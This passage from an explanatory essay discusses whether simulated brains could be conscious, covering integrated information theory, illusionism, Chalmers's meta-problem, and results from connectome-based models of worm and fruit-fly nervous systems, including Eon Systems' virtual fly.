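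The postulates all concern what Tononi calls cause–effect power. A system has this power if other things can change its state and its state affects what happens next. To measure it, researchers would put the system into every possible state and record what follows. A set of units that satisfies all five postulates is a complex, and in the theory, an experience is identical to the structure of causes and effects within a complex. In the current version, φ measures how much the whole adds to its parts, and Φ measures the richness of the entire structure. Earlier versions used Φ for the first quantity as well.

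Wilson reads Leibniz as claiming that no description of a machine's parts could show that the machine was a single subject. If IIT is right, that claim is false, because a description of how the parts affect one another can show this.

### Two counters that do the same thing

Two small counter circuits, A and B, show how the measure works. Each has two switches, $x$ and $y$, that update at every tick. In counter A, $x$ takes the old value of $y$, and $y$ takes the opposite of the old value of $x$. In counter B, $y$ flips, and $x$ becomes 1 if exactly one of the switches was 1 before the tick, and 0 otherwise. Each counter has a lamp that comes on when the counter is in its fourth state.

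| Tick | Counter A $(x, y)$ | Counter B $(x, y)$ | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0,0) | (0,0) | off |
| 1 | (0,1) | (0,1) | off |
| 2 | (1,1) | (1,0) | off |
| 3 | (1,0) | (1,1) | on |
| 4 | (0,0) | (0,0) | off |

The lamps flash together, and each counter goes round a cycle of four internal states. To find out whether a counter is more than its parts, we cut the connection from one switch to the other and feed the second switch a coin toss instead. A simplified version of the calculation is

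$$\varphi = p \log_2 \frac{p}{p_{\text{cut}}}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the next state in the intact system and $p_{\text{cut}}$ is the probability of the same state after the cut. The full theory does the same for causes and takes the smaller result.

From (0,0), counter A is certain to go to (0,1), so $p$ is 1. If we cut the connection from $x$ to $y$, then $y$ is as likely to become 0 as 1, so the probability of (0,1) falls to one half and φ is 1. Cutting the connection from $y$ to $x$ gives the same answer. In counter B, $y$ flips without any signal from $x$, so cutting that direction changes nothing. The calculation always uses the cut that makes the least difference, so φ is 0. Counter A is therefore a single complex, whereas counter B is two switches, one of which influences the other.

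*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) gives three larger networks of this kind, with the same behaviour and equivalent sequences of internal states. Two are complexes with equal φ, but one has a richer structure. The third splits into two smaller complexes. According to the theory, the three differ in what they experience.

This doesn't yet conflict with Chalmers's version of functionalism. His definition of organisation includes the rules for each component, and the two counters have different rules.

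A network in which signals only travel forwards always has a φ of 0, because the later parts never affect the earlier ones. Kanai and Ma left open whether the long chain that reproduces their two switches could differ from them in experience. According to IIT, the chain as a whole has no experience. Tononi and Koch add that a forward-only network could in principle approximate all of a person's responses over a limited time, and would be a perfect "zombie". Critics have used this equivalence to argue against IIT, in what they call the unfolding argument.

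Surprisingly, the theory also implies that a circuit as simple as counter A has some minimal experience, because its φ is above zero. Tononi and Koch accept this implication for an equally simple circuit, a light sensor with a memory element, though they find it nearly impossible to imagine what the experience would be like.

Tononi and Koch support integrated information theory with evidence from brain damage and brain stimulation. The cerebellum contains 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, yet people who lose most of it become clumsy without becoming less conscious. They think this is because the cerebellum is wired as small modules that work largely independently. They also cite experiments in which researchers stimulated the cortex with a magnetic pulse. In conscious people the pulse set off a widespread and varied response, but in deep sleep or under anaesthesia the response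 stayed local or became uniform.

This evidence supports a link between consciousness and integration in brains. It is much weaker evidence for Φ, the theory's exact measure of integration, because nobody can calculate Φ for a brain, and a 2025 test designed jointly with supporters of a rival theory contradicted some predictions of both theories. It is also weak evidence for conclusions about computers, which Tononi and Koch present as an extrapolation from cases where we know more.

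### The simulated brain and the real computer

Suppose one of Anna's neurons excites another. In her brain, the first cell acts directly on the second. In the simulation, the first neuron's spike and the second neuron's voltage are numbers stored in separate parts of the memory, with no wire running from one to the other. The processor fetches both numbers, along with the strength of the connection, then calculates the second neuron's new voltage and stores it.

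Tononi and Koch conclude that a simulated brain has the brain's causal power only virtually. They compare it to a simulated giant star, which doesn't bend space and time around the computer. The computer itself is as real as a brain, so they would apply the theory to its physical components, such as transistors. They suspect the computer would break up into many tiny complexes with low Φ, because each component in a digital circuit receives signals from, and sends signals to, only a few others.

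On its own, the comparison with a star is no more persuasive than Searle's comparison with a storm. But Tononi and Koch's theory specifies which physical property is missing and how to calculate it.

### The four-gate network and its simulator

Tononi and Koch only suspected that a computer would break up. *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) works through examples small enough to analyse. Each example has two systems made of on/off units, one of which is a basic stored-program computer that simulates the other. Such a computer keeps its instructions in memory, so we can change its job without rewiring it.

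Tononi and colleagues describe one pair. The target is a network of four logic gates called P, Q, R and S. The computer that simulates it has 117 gates, and it reproduces everything the target does. The analysis gives very different results for the two:

| | Target network | Computer that simulates it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of gates | 4 | 117 |
| φ of the whole | Above 0 | 0 |
| Complexes | One, containing all four gates | Several small ones, such as the clock and memory registers |
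| Structure | Many causes and effects, with relations among them | Trivial in each small complex |
| If the computer simulates another network instead | Not applicable | The structures stay the same |

A single one-way connection can reduce the φ of a whole system to 0, as in counter B. Ordinary computers have many such connections. For example, the clock sets the pace for the other circuits, which usually have no effect on it.

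The last row of the table matters most for Anna. If the small complexes are the same whatever the computer simulates, then whatever experience they have can't depend on whose brain is being simulated. They would have the same trivial experiences whether the computer simulated Anna with a headache, Anna asleep or the weather.

Findlay and colleagues conclude that a system can match another's function without matching its experience, whatever the function is. They are more cautious about brains, saying that a computer could "possibly" simulate our neurons without replicating our experience. Their calculation shows what IIT implies, but it is not evidence that IIT is true. A functionalist can accept every number in it and still conclude that φ does not measure experience.

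### Chips wired like neurons

Under integrated information theory, whether a model of the brain could be conscious depends on its hardware. In neuromorphic chips, physical circuits act as neurons and send signals to one another directly. In a note to the preprint of their paper, *Consciousness* (2014), Tononi and Koch see no reason why a hardware model of this kind couldn't one day approximate our level of consciousness. The model could not be software running on a digital computer, because a chip that only ran a neural program would have the same problem as before.

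Anna's researchers could therefore have two machines that simulate the same spikes and give the same answers, though one has rich experiences and the other has almost none. They couldn't tell which was which from the simulated voltages and would have to examine the circuits.

This creates a problem for IIT in a version of Chalmers's replacement argument. Suppose the surgeons have already replaced each of Anna's neurons with a chip. If each chip counts as a single unit, her experience may survive. Engineers then transfer the chips' work, a few at a time, to one central processor. Anna keeps describing the basketball game in the same words, but IIT implies that her experience breaks up at some stage. In *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, Shanahan (2015) uses variations on gradual replacement to criticise the claim that a conventional computer could never be conscious, although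 he doesn't reject IIT outright.

Chalmers objected that he knew of no fundamental law under which experience would suddenly disappear, but IIT supplies one. Tononi and Koch predict a sudden change even in living brains. If we gradually weakened the 200 million fibres that connect the two hemispheres, a minimal further change would at some point split one mind into two. This would happen when the whole brain's Φ fell below that of each hemisphere.

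It is harder for IIT to explain why we should trust what people say about their experience. Shanahan also finds tensions in the theory's account of self-knowledge. They could arise because a simulation of Tononi's brain would write down the same five axioms and insist that they were beyond doubt. Tononi can reply that he knows his own experience directly, whereas the simulation has none. That reply is consistent, but it means that the brain process that leads him to write down the axioms would have produced the same words without the experience.

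### Compared with Searle and the functionalists

Tononi and Koch note that Searle and Leibniz made a similar point about simulation. Searle never identified the causal powers that a program leaves out, but IIT does. According to *Consciousness and AI* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the theory makes consciousness depend on properties that are neither computational nor distinctively biological.

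IIT gives no reason to think that the water pipes form a large complex while the man turns every valve. If the pipes worked one another's valves, however, the network might have the same causal structure as the Chinese speaker's brain. IIT would then imply that the network has the same experience as she does, which Searle would deny.

IIT also implies that Block's nation of neurons has no experience of its own, as long as its citizens' brains are more integrated than the nation is. For the same reason, two people in conversation have two separate experiences and no third belonging to the pair. They affect each other, so together they have a Φ above zero, but each brain has a much higher Φ alone, and complexes can't overlap. In the preprint, Tononi and Koch accept the strange consequence that if direct links between two brains made the pair more integrated than either brain, a single new mind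 would replace both people's minds.

Although they reach different conclusions, functionalists and supporters of IIT both look for causal structure, find it by intervening on the system, and don't care about the material as such. Functionalists ask whether the simulated neurons depend on one another as Anna's neurons do, while IIT requires the physical units to have the right causes and effects. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) explains that IIT considers every subset of those units as well as the whole.

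### Which level of causation counts?

The interactions between simulated neurons are real, even though the processor mediates all of them. If an engineer raises the number for one neuron's voltage, the numbers for its neighbours change a step later. A functionalist can argue that this is the causal structure that matters, and that looking at transistors is like looking for Anna's thoughts among the atoms of her brain.

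Kanai and Ma develop this reply. They argue that treating the hardware elements as the units is a choice made from outside the system. IIT could in principle apply instead to units that combine hardware variables, which might better capture the system's own organisation. They also question exclusion, since without it a simulation might have Anna's experience at the level of neurons, whatever happens among the transistors.

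IIT's supporters already allow larger units, because they think human consciousness probably depends on neurons, or groups of neurons, rather than molecules. Tononi and colleagues start from the smallest units that can make a difference, to leave nothing out, then compare larger units and longer intervals and select the level with the highest φ. But a large unit qualifies only if it satisfies the postulates itself, which includes being irreducible to its own parts.

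A simulated neuron probably would not qualify as a unit. The piece of memory that holds its voltage does nothing until the processor reads it. If we count the processor as part of one simulated neuron, we have to count it as part of all the others, so the units overlap. A living neuron has its own membrane and its own machinery for firing. This principled difference answers the objection that the theory is simply biased towards hardware.

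If simulated neurons did qualify as units, exclusion might even support the claim that the simulation is conscious. A whole simulated brain, measured in those units, would presumably be far more integrated than any small cluster of transistors, and exclusion assigns consciousness only to the most integrated of a set of overlapping systems. The dispute about units therefore has to be settled first.

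Where exclusion does decide the matter, the argument for it is weaker. Tononi and Koch say that attributing causes to overlapping systems would count the same difference several times. But we often explain one event at two levels without supposing that it happened twice. A neuron fires because its neighbours excited it, and also because certain ion channels opened. The axiom also doesn't establish the postulate. Anna's experience may have definite borders, but that doesn't rule out another experience in an overlapping part of her brain, since she wouldn't be aware of it. Tononi and Koch acknowledge that nobody has proved that the axioms lead to just one set of postulates.

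### Using the simulation to measure Anna's brain

Even if the simulation feels nothing, IIT gives researchers a reason to build it. Tononi and colleagues describe simulated neurons as a convenient shortcut for working out the causal structure of a real brain. Researchers can't put Anna's brain into every possible state, but in principle they can do this with an accurate model of it. They could then use the model to calculate her Φ, even though the machine running it has a Φ close to zero.

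The researchers would need to intervene, because reading out the voltages would miss part of the structure. According to IIT, a silent neuron contributes to experience if it could have fired, but not if a drug has disabled it. Anna's brain might produce exactly the same spikes in both cases. The difference would show up in the simulation only when the researchers stimulated the silent cells.

The calculation is infeasible at anything near this scale. A network of $n$ on/off units has $2^n$ states, so the four-gate network has 16. For the 127,400 neurons of the fruit fly model, treated as simple switches, the number of states has more than 38,000 digits.

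## The illusionist case that nothing is left to explain

Tononi builds his theory on axioms that he thinks nobody can doubt, since each of us can check them against our own experience. Illusionists think this way of checking misleads us. Keith Frankish argues in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness* (2016) that introspection gives us a partial and distorted picture of our own mental states. When Anna looks at a tomato, cells in her brain register its colour, compare it with other colours, call up memories and make her hungry. When she introspects, all this seems to her to be one simple quality, the redness of her experience. Frankish holds that nothing in her brain or anywhere else has that quality.

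Frankish compares explaining consciousness to explaining psychokinesis, the supposed power to move objects by thought. If someone seems to have this power, we could revise physics to make room for it, try to explain it by forces we already know about, or look for the trick. Frankish recommends looking for the trick. He calls the task of explaining why we seem to have experiences the illusion problem, and he doesn't claim to have solved it.

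Frankish accepts that Anna sees the tomato, enjoys the sight of it and can talk about it. He also accepts that her brain states have some property that leads her to think they have a feel. This "quasi-phenomenal" property is an ordinary physical one, though perhaps complicated. Many philosophers hold a milder view, on which the feel of red is real but less private and indescribable than it seems. Frankish doubts that this view is stable, because once we take away the privacy and the indescribability, he can't see what remains of the feel except whatever makes us believe in it.

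If illusionists are right, a good simulation of Anna's brain leaves nothing out. It discriminates colours, remembers, attends, reports and is convinced that it has an inner life, and there is nothing more to Anna's mind. Chalmers also treats Anna and her simulation alike, but he thinks both have experience as well as these functions, whereas an illusionist thinks neither has experience.

### Why the mill and the room seem empty

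Daniel Dennett, illusionism's leading defender, complained in *Facing up to the hard question of consciousness* (2018) that researchers follow a signal inwards from the eye until it "enters consciousness" but seldom ask what happens next. When Anna becomes aware of the tomato, she can name it, decide not to eat it, or remember it tomorrow. Dennett thinks that explaining all such effects would explain consciousness.

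Dennett thinks people resist illusionism because they imagine a place in the brain where experience is finally displayed. A television turns signals back into colours on a screen, but in the brain, spikes from the eye lead only to more spikes, which represent colours without being coloured. Recognition, amusement and delight must somehow come from billions of neurons that are, in his words, "oblivious to the larger perspective they are helping to create".

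On this account, Leibniz's visitor finds no perception because he is looking at parts that each do a tiny fraction of the work. Illusionists object that, with both the mill and the Chinese room, we are supposed to imagine a mechanism that does everything a mind does, but we actually picture something far simpler, such as a few cogs or a man with a rulebook. The man's answers are as good as a native speaker's, so his rules must enable him to explain why a joke about hamburgers is funny, notice that the questioner has changed the subject and correct something he wrote an hour earlier. Few people imagine rules this capable when they judge that the room understands nothing.

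This is a good reason to distrust our first reaction to the room. It doesn't show that a sufficiently complicated room would understand Chinese, and it is weaker against the water-pipe example, where Searle explicitly includes every synapse. It also doesn't close the explanatory gap, because Chalmers's argument about structure and dynamics applies to a mechanism of any complexity.

### The comparison with life

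Vitalists believed that living things contain something beyond their mechanisms. In *Facing Backwards on the Problem of Consciousness*, Dennett (1996) imagines a vitalist who admits that biologists will explain reproduction, growth, metabolism and self-repair, but calls these the easy problems. This vitalist says the hard problem is life itself, since he can imagine something that does all of these things without being alive. Dennett answers that the vitalist's "exercise in imagination has misfired" and that there is no further fact about being alive for biologists to explain.

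Dennett aimed this at Chalmers, who had separated the "easy" problems of explaining abilities such as attention and report from the "hard problem" of why any of them comes with experience. Chalmers agrees that the vitalist is confused but thinks the two cases differ. Vitalists doubted that a physical mechanism could do what living things do, and biologists removed the doubt by finding the mechanisms. Chalmers accepts that a mechanism could do everything Anna does, but he wants to know why doing it feels like something.

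Dennett replies that the functions are what puzzle us, whether we realise it or not. He lists what impresses him about his own consciousness, including his "sinking feelings of foreboding", his ability to weep at the memory of someone's death, and his inability to keep more than a few things in mind at once. He regards each as something his mind does or is disposed to do. He thinks that if we subtract them all, nothing is left except some people's "weird conviction" that something remains.

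Dennett's list is persuasive about foreboding, which would hardly be foreboding if it didn't make him expect the worst. It is less persuasive about toothache. We tell that a plant is alive by what it does, so an explanation of what living things do was always likely to explain life. But Anna doesn't discover that her tooth hurts by noticing that she is holding her jaw, and her pain doesn't seem to her to be a function. An illusionist agrees that it doesn't seem like one, but answers that her introspection is wrong. The history of vitalism shows that people can be convinced something is left to explain when nothing is. That is a reason to be cautious about making the same claim for pain, though it doesn't settle who is right.

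Comparing consciousness to life is also in tension with calling it an illusion. People lost interest in a vital force once biologists explained what living things do, so the comparison suggests that our puzzlement about experience will fade too. But Frankish compares experience to a visual illusion that persists after we learn how it works. He hopes that a complete theory would persuade us, on reflection, that no hard problem remains, but he doesn't expect it to change how things seem to us. If Anna's researchers explained everything her brain does and still felt that something was missing, that would seem to weaken the comparison with life but not illusionism.

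### Tracing a report to its causes

Both sides can study why people believe something is left to explain. In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers (2018) defines the "meta-problem" as explaining why we think consciousness is hard to explain. People say that brain processes could never account for the look of red, or that a robot might do everything we do and feel nothing. Saying such things is behaviour, so it should have an explanation like any other behaviour. To avoid taking sides, Chalmers asks for a "topic-neutral" explanation, one that doesn't mention consciousness or anything equivalent.

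He also sketches the answer he considers most promising. A brain that has to track its own states will contain a model of them. The model leaves out the underlying mechanisms, so it represents seeing red as a simple relation to a simple quality. A person with such a brain will feel sure that she is in direct contact with the quality but will be able to say little about what it is.

Luke Muehlhauser and Buck Shlegeris built a small program based partly on ideas of this kind. According to Chalmers, its simple reports were structured somewhat like ours, although most people would deny that such a basic program was conscious. This is a reason not to treat such reports as proof that a machine has experiences, but it doesn't show that human reports have the same cause as the program's.

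An emulation of Anna's brain would let researchers look for the cause directly. Suppose they show it a tomato, and it says, "There is something about this red that I can't describe." If they have saved the state of every neuron at every step, they can then do the following:

1. Start with the neurons that control speech, and use the matrix of connections to find which cells had just excited or inhibited them.
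2. Repeat this for those cells, working back towards the eyes and towards whatever her memories contributed.
3. Return to the saved state from just before the remark, silence one group of cells and run the emulation again.
4. Silence other groups of the same size, to check that the effect is specific to the first.

The first two steps would not be enough, because almost everything in the brain would appear to be a cause of the remark. If each neuron receives signals from a thousand others, there are $1000^4 = 10^{12}$ paths leading back just four connections, more than the number of neurons in the brain. The third step narrows the search, but the researchers need to choose a good comparison. Disconnecting the eyes would stop the remark, but only because Anna's emulation could no longer see the tomato. The informative result would be a group of cells whose removal leaves the emulation able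 to find the tomato, match it to a paint chart and call it red, but no longer inclined to say that anything about the red is indescribable.

If Chalmers's sketch is right, these cells belong to the brain's model of its own seeing. The researchers could test this by adding connections that give the model access to details it normally lacks. The emulation might then describe the red as a position on several scales and stop calling it mysterious.

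When the remark stops, the researchers may have removed an experience, or they may have removed only the emulation's ability to notice it. An illusionist would say that they have removed a false belief.

### Does the cause undermine the belief?

Suppose the trace succeeds. The researchers can explain the whole remark by spikes, synapses and a model of seeing, without mentioning experience. They also confirm that the same process occurs in Anna's own brain. Chalmers sets out, and rejects, a "debunking argument" that this would undermine what she believes about herself. Applied to Anna, it runs:

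1. There is a correct explanation of Anna's belief that she has experiences, and this explanation is independent of experience.
2. If a belief has a correct explanation that is independent of what the belief is about, the belief is not justified.
3. So Anna's belief that she has experiences is not justified.

Frankish uses a similar argument against the view that experience is non-physical. If we could fully explain people's belief in UFOs by causes that had nothing to do with UFOs, we would have reason to regard UFOs as illusory. He thinks we should treat non-physical experience the same way.

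The trace shows that the explanation doesn't mention experience, but not that it is independent of experience. Chalmers points out that physicists could explain our beliefs about tables by describing only particles, without mentioning tables. Those beliefs would still be justified, because the particles make up the tables. Similarly, if Papineau is right that experiences are identical with brain processes, the trace may have included Anna's experience, described as a brain process.

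Realists who reject this identity can say that experience *realises* the process, meaning that it carries out the steps the explanation describes. Neurons carry out a brain's computations in the same way, though a diagram of those computations needn't mention them. Chalmers has some sympathy for the idea that experience plays this role in the process the researchers trace. A biological naturalist could add that experience carries out the steps in Anna's living brain and something else carries them out in the emulation, even though the researchers would find the same causal steps in both.

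Chalmers has also defended the view that Anna's direct acquaintance with her pain, rather than the causes of her belief, justifies her belief that she is in pain. Frankish objects that acquaintance could make no difference to what she thinks or says. Her brain has to represent the pain before she can think or say anything about it, and any process that produces representations can go wrong. The objection is serious because the trace would cover everything that affected Anna's words, and acquaintance would not appear in it as a separate step.

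A realist who blocks the debunking argument still has to explain why our beliefs about experience are true. If the structure of the process can produce these beliefs with or without experience, their truth starts to look like luck. Chalmers admits that this makes him uncomfortable. He suggests testing any theory on which experience is real by whether the mechanism it identifies as the basis of experience plays a central part in causing our judgements about experience. Integrated information theory has trouble with this test, since a computer with a φ of zero could make the same judgements. Biological theories do too, if a silicon duplicate of Anna would talk as she does.

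Chalmers nevertheless rejects illusionism, because he holds that people sometimes feel pain and that if illusionism is true, nobody does. An illusionist will reply that the illusion makes it seem obvious to everyone that people feel pain. Chalmers accepts that illusionism predicts this, but says his evidence is the pain itself, not the fact that he finds it obvious. No recording of his neurons could resolve this disagreement, because both sides already expect him to say what he says.

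Tartaglia argues in *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?* that illusionism combined with physicalism undermines too much, because if our judgements about experience have no rational basis, we also lose the basis we need to explain how we arrived at our physical picture of the world. An illusionist can answer that a scientist's reading of a voltmeter depends on the voltage, whatever it is like to look at the dial. The debunking argument applies only to beliefs whose causes are independent of what they are about.

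Whichever position is right, a successful trace would identify the cells that lead Anna to call red indescribable. It would also count against Descartes's view that an immaterial mind must act on the brain to produce such remarks, since the emulation would produce them from the rules for its neurons alone. Only an illusionist would infer that there was never anything indescribable for Anna to talk about. That inference needs the further premise that we should believe in experience only if we need it to explain what people think and say. The premise is reasonable for UFOs, which most of us know about only from other people's reports, but realists deny that Anna knows about her own pain in that way. In *The Hard Problem Isn’t Getting Any Easier*, White (2021) argues that each of the main positions can explain such reports in its own terms, and that we can't tell which explanation is correct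 without already assuming one of them.

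## What simulated nervous systems have shown so far

Nobody can yet trace a remark back through an emulation of Anna's brain, but neuroscientists do something similar with much smaller animals. They switch cells on or off in a computer model, note which other cells respond, and then repeat the experiment in living animals to check the model. Two of the animals they know best are the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* and the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*.

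### Why the worm's wiring was not enough

*C. elegans* is a transparent worm about a millimetre long. The adult hermaphrodite has 302 neurons, and biologists published a map of their connections in 1986. Nobody has emulated the worm in the decades since, which suggests that a modeller needs more than a wiring diagram.

Zanichelli and colleagues report that models based on the map, some with simulated bodies, now reproduce specific behaviours. But in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, Davy Deng, a doctoral student who works on digital brains of small animals, points out that nobody has emulated the worm's brain activity. He concludes that a wiring diagram alone does not contain enough information to simulate a brain.

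The wiring map doesn't show how strong each synapse is, which can affect whether a neuron fires. Suppose a neuron receives ten synapses from a cell that excites it and ten from a cell that inhibits it, and both cells fire at once. If all the synapses are equally strong, the two effects cancel out. If the excitatory synapses are twice as strong as the inhibitory ones, the neuron's voltage rises and it may fire.

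Modellers can try to infer the connection strengths from recordings of the worm's activity, but Zanichelli and colleagues say that many different settings often fit the same recordings, and that researchers very rarely have both the wiring and the activity of the same individual. They see more promise in experiments that stimulate or silence chosen neurons. Researchers have proposed doing this systematically for the worm's whole nervous system.

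The map also leaves out signals that don't cross synapses. Neurons release neuropeptides, small molecules that can drift to cells the sender has no synapse with. Shiu and colleagues cite recordings in which the worm's wiring was a poor guide to how activity spread between neurons, and they attribute this to such signals.

If a connectome is only a map of connections, the worm is evidence against the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung's slogan "I am my connectome", which Mineault quotes. None of this counts against functionalism, because the worm's map lacks the rules for how each neuron responds to its inputs.

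### A fly brain with one free parameter

A crude model of the fly has done surprisingly well, given the worm's record. Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron the same electrical constants and assumed that each stays silent until something excites it. They set their one free parameter, the effect of a single synapse ($w$), so that when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, the motor neuron MN9 fired at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, the tube through which the fly eats.

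So the researchers built the fly's response to sugar into the model. They did not build in the route by which the signal travels from the sugar sensors to MN9. To find it, they

1. activated the sugar sensors and listed the 200 neurons that responded most;
2. activated each of these neurons on its own, to see whether it could make MN9 fire;
3. activated the sugar sensors again with one of the 200 silenced, to see whether MN9's firing fell by at least a fifth, and repeated this for each of the others.

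In the model, 47 neurons could drive MN9, and 14 of them also seemed necessary. Earlier experiments on living flies had identified ten types of cell that respond to sugar and make a fly extend its proboscis. In the model, all ten responded to sugar and eight drove MN9. The model was less accurate at predicting which cells are necessary. Five of the ten types are necessary in living flies, but only three of those five had a large enough effect when silenced in the model.

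To check that the particular wiring mattered, the researchers shuffled the connection strengths at random. Sugar activated MN9 in every simulation with the real strengths and in 1 of 100 with shuffled ones. (They had tuned $w$ on the real wiring, which gave it some advantage.)

They also tested predictions that nobody had checked before. Flies have taste neurons called Ir94e neurons that respond to low concentrations of salt. Other researchers had suggested that these neurons attract flies to salt, but in the model they inhibited MN9. The model also predicted that a strong bitter taste would stop a fly from responding even to very strong sugar, whereas strong Ir94e activity would not. The researchers tested both predictions with optogenetics, which genetically alters chosen neurons so that light can switch them on or off. Switching on either the bitter or the Ir94e neurons made flies less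 likely to extend the proboscis for a weak sugar solution, but only the bitter neurons stopped them from responding to a solution twenty times stronger.

The model also implied that silencing any of six cell types would make thirsty flies respond less to water, but that silencing any of five others would not. Nine of these eleven predictions were correct.

The researchers then applied the same model to grooming, without retuning it. When something disturbs a fly's antennae, touch-sensitive neurons excite cells called aBN1 and aBN2, which excite cells called aDN1 and aDN2. The fly then cleans its antennae with its front legs. Biologists had already worked out this circuit, and the model identified members of each group from the wiring.

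The model also predicted that only one of two sets of touch-sensitive neurons would strongly activate aBN1, which we would not have expected from counting synapses. Both sets connect directly to aBN1, the one that strongly activates it through 103 synapses and the other through 78. Recordings from living flies matched the prediction. The set with 78 synapses also excites three cells that appear to inhibit aBN1, which may explain the difference. When the researchers silenced those three cells in the simulation, aBN1 responded to that set, but they have not yet tried this in a fly.

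### What the accuracy figures measure

*The first multi behavior brain upload*, a company announcement reprinted by Human Progress, claims that this model "predicted motor behavior at 95% accuracy". Futurism repeats the figure, but Shiu and colleagues report 91 per cent. Neither figure measures how often a simulated fly behaves like a real one.

The 95 per cent probably comes from one experiment, in which the researchers switched on 106 types of cell, one type at a time, and watched whether the fly lifted its proboscis:

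| | Fly lifted its proboscis | Fly did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted that it would | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted that it would not | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 cell types, or 95 per cent. But most cells in this part of the brain don't make a fly lift its proboscis, so answering "no" every time would have been right for 92 types, or 87 per cent. The model's positive predictions are much better evidence for it. Ten of the eleven were correct, whereas eleven types picked at random would have included only one or two that make the fly respond. The model still missed four of the fourteen types that do.

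The 91 per cent covers all 164 predictions the researchers could check, including these 106. Without them, the figure is 84 per cent. Nearly all the predictions were about whether something happens, such as whether a cell responds to water. Shiu and colleagues don't trust the model to predict how fast a neuron fires.

The model failed to reproduce the effect of a cell type called Phantom, which makes living flies extend the proboscis. Phantom inhibits another cell, Scapula, which inhibits a cell that drives feeding. The researchers suspect that Phantom works in living flies by quietening Scapula. Scapula is already silent in the model, so inhibiting it has no effect.

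The model's other wrong prediction concerned Usnea, a cell type that living flies need for feeding but that seemed unimportant in the model. The researchers guessed that Usnea works through neuropeptides, which the wiring doesn't show and the model leaves out. When they disrupted a gene that these cells need to process neuropeptides, the flies fed as poorly as if the cells had been silenced.

### Wiring plus a task

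*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. Neurons of the same type share their electrical properties, but the constants differ between types, which leaves 734 unknown numbers. The researchers didn't use any recordings of neurons to set these numbers. They used deep learning to adjust them until the model got better at estimating how each part of the scene was moving in film clips.

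The researchers then compared the simulated neurons with what 26 earlier studies had found in real ones. Some visual neurons respond more to light getting brighter, and others to light getting dimmer. Experiments had established this preference for 32 of the cell types, and the typical prediction from the ten best versions of the model was right for all 32. The models also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 cells, the fly's best-known motion detectors, detect motion and that the cells feeding into them don't.

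We can follow how a simulated T4 cell detects an edge moving upwards. It receives fast excitation from the centre of its patch of the visual field, and delayed inhibition from a point just above. Suppose the edge takes 50 milliseconds to get from one point to the other, and the inhibition takes an extra 50 milliseconds to arrive:

| Direction of the edge | Excitation arrives | Inhibition arrives | Result |
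|---|---|---|---|
| Upwards | 0 ms | 100 ms | The cell responds before the inhibition reaches it |
| Downwards | 50 ms | 50 ms | They cancel out |

The times are invented, but the arrangement matches what experimenters have found in living flies. The arrangement emerged from the wiring and the requirement to detect motion, and nobody programmed it into the model.

Lappalainen and colleagues also tested whether they needed both the wiring and the task. When they kept the full wiring but chose the 734 numbers at random, the model still predicted which cells prefer brightening or dimming, but it predicted poorly which directions of motion they respond to. When they kept the task but used only information about which cell types connect to which, the predictions were poor. The second result suggests that a network can learn to do what the fly's visual system does and still work differently inside.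 Knowing the detailed structure can therefore help researchers predict hidden activity that they could not predict from the task alone.

Even together, the wiring and the task did not always determine how the model's cells responded. The researchers trained fifty versions of the model with the same connections. One kind of T4 cell responds to upward motion in real flies, but in the model it responded to upward motion in some versions, downward motion in others, and had no preferred direction in the rest. The versions that matched real flies did only slightly better at the task on average. A single measurement from a living fly could show which versions were right about T4. It would also establish the properties of two other cell types, because the cells that feed into T4 had swapped roles in the downward versions.

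These comparisons are somewhat weaker evidence than the feeding experiments, since biologists already knew the answers and had a good idea of which task to choose. The model makes some untested predictions, including a possible second pathway for detecting motion. It was wrong about one well-studied cell type, Tm4.

Both fly models may have succeeded partly because of features of the fly brain. Mineault notes that fly brains vary little between individuals and that their wiring determines much of what they do, whereas learning shapes much more of what the mammalian cortex does. Sparse wiring also helps. In a test on artificial networks, Lappalainen and colleagues found that a map of which neurons connect predicted activity well when only a tenth of the possible connections existed (a correlation of 0.85), but much less well when four fifths did (0.38). Success with a fly's sense of taste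 is therefore only modest evidence that the same method would work on Anna.

### A simulated brain in a simulated body

In March 2026, the start-up Eon Systems showed a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean itself and then eats. According to Futurism, co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross described it as "a copy of a biological brain" that was making a body move. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more cautious.

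The team, which includes Philip Shiu, combined his brain model, Lappalainen's model of vision and an existing model of a fly's body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the program

1. turns events in the virtual world into activity in sensory neurons, so that virtual dust excites the touch neurons in the antennae;
2. updates the brain model;
3. reads the activity of a few neurons that carry commands out of the brain;
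4. moves the body, which changes what the fly senses next.

A fly has over a thousand neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, and the program uses only a handful. Two of them control steering, and another controls forward speed. The team chose by hand how strongly each one affects the body. The leg movements come from separate controllers, which other researchers had trained to imitate walking flies. Eon Systems compares this to predicting what a car will do from its steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. The program also simulates the visual system, but the company calls its activity somewhat "decorative" because it has little effect on what the simulated fly does.

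The video shows that a brain model in a feedback loop with a body can select among a few actions. It adds little evidence about the brain itself, because Shiu and colleagues had already tested the feeding and grooming circuits without a body, and the walking depends more on the trained controllers than on the connectome. Eon Systems says its results don't prove that structure alone is enough to recover everything a fly does.

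Outsiders have found the claim hard to check. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the company published code for the brain model, which was based on the 2024 paper, but not for the link between brain and body, which was new. In *You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?*, a blogger describes spending about three days trying to replicate at least part of the system from the company's description, and complains that nobody can verify the original without its code.

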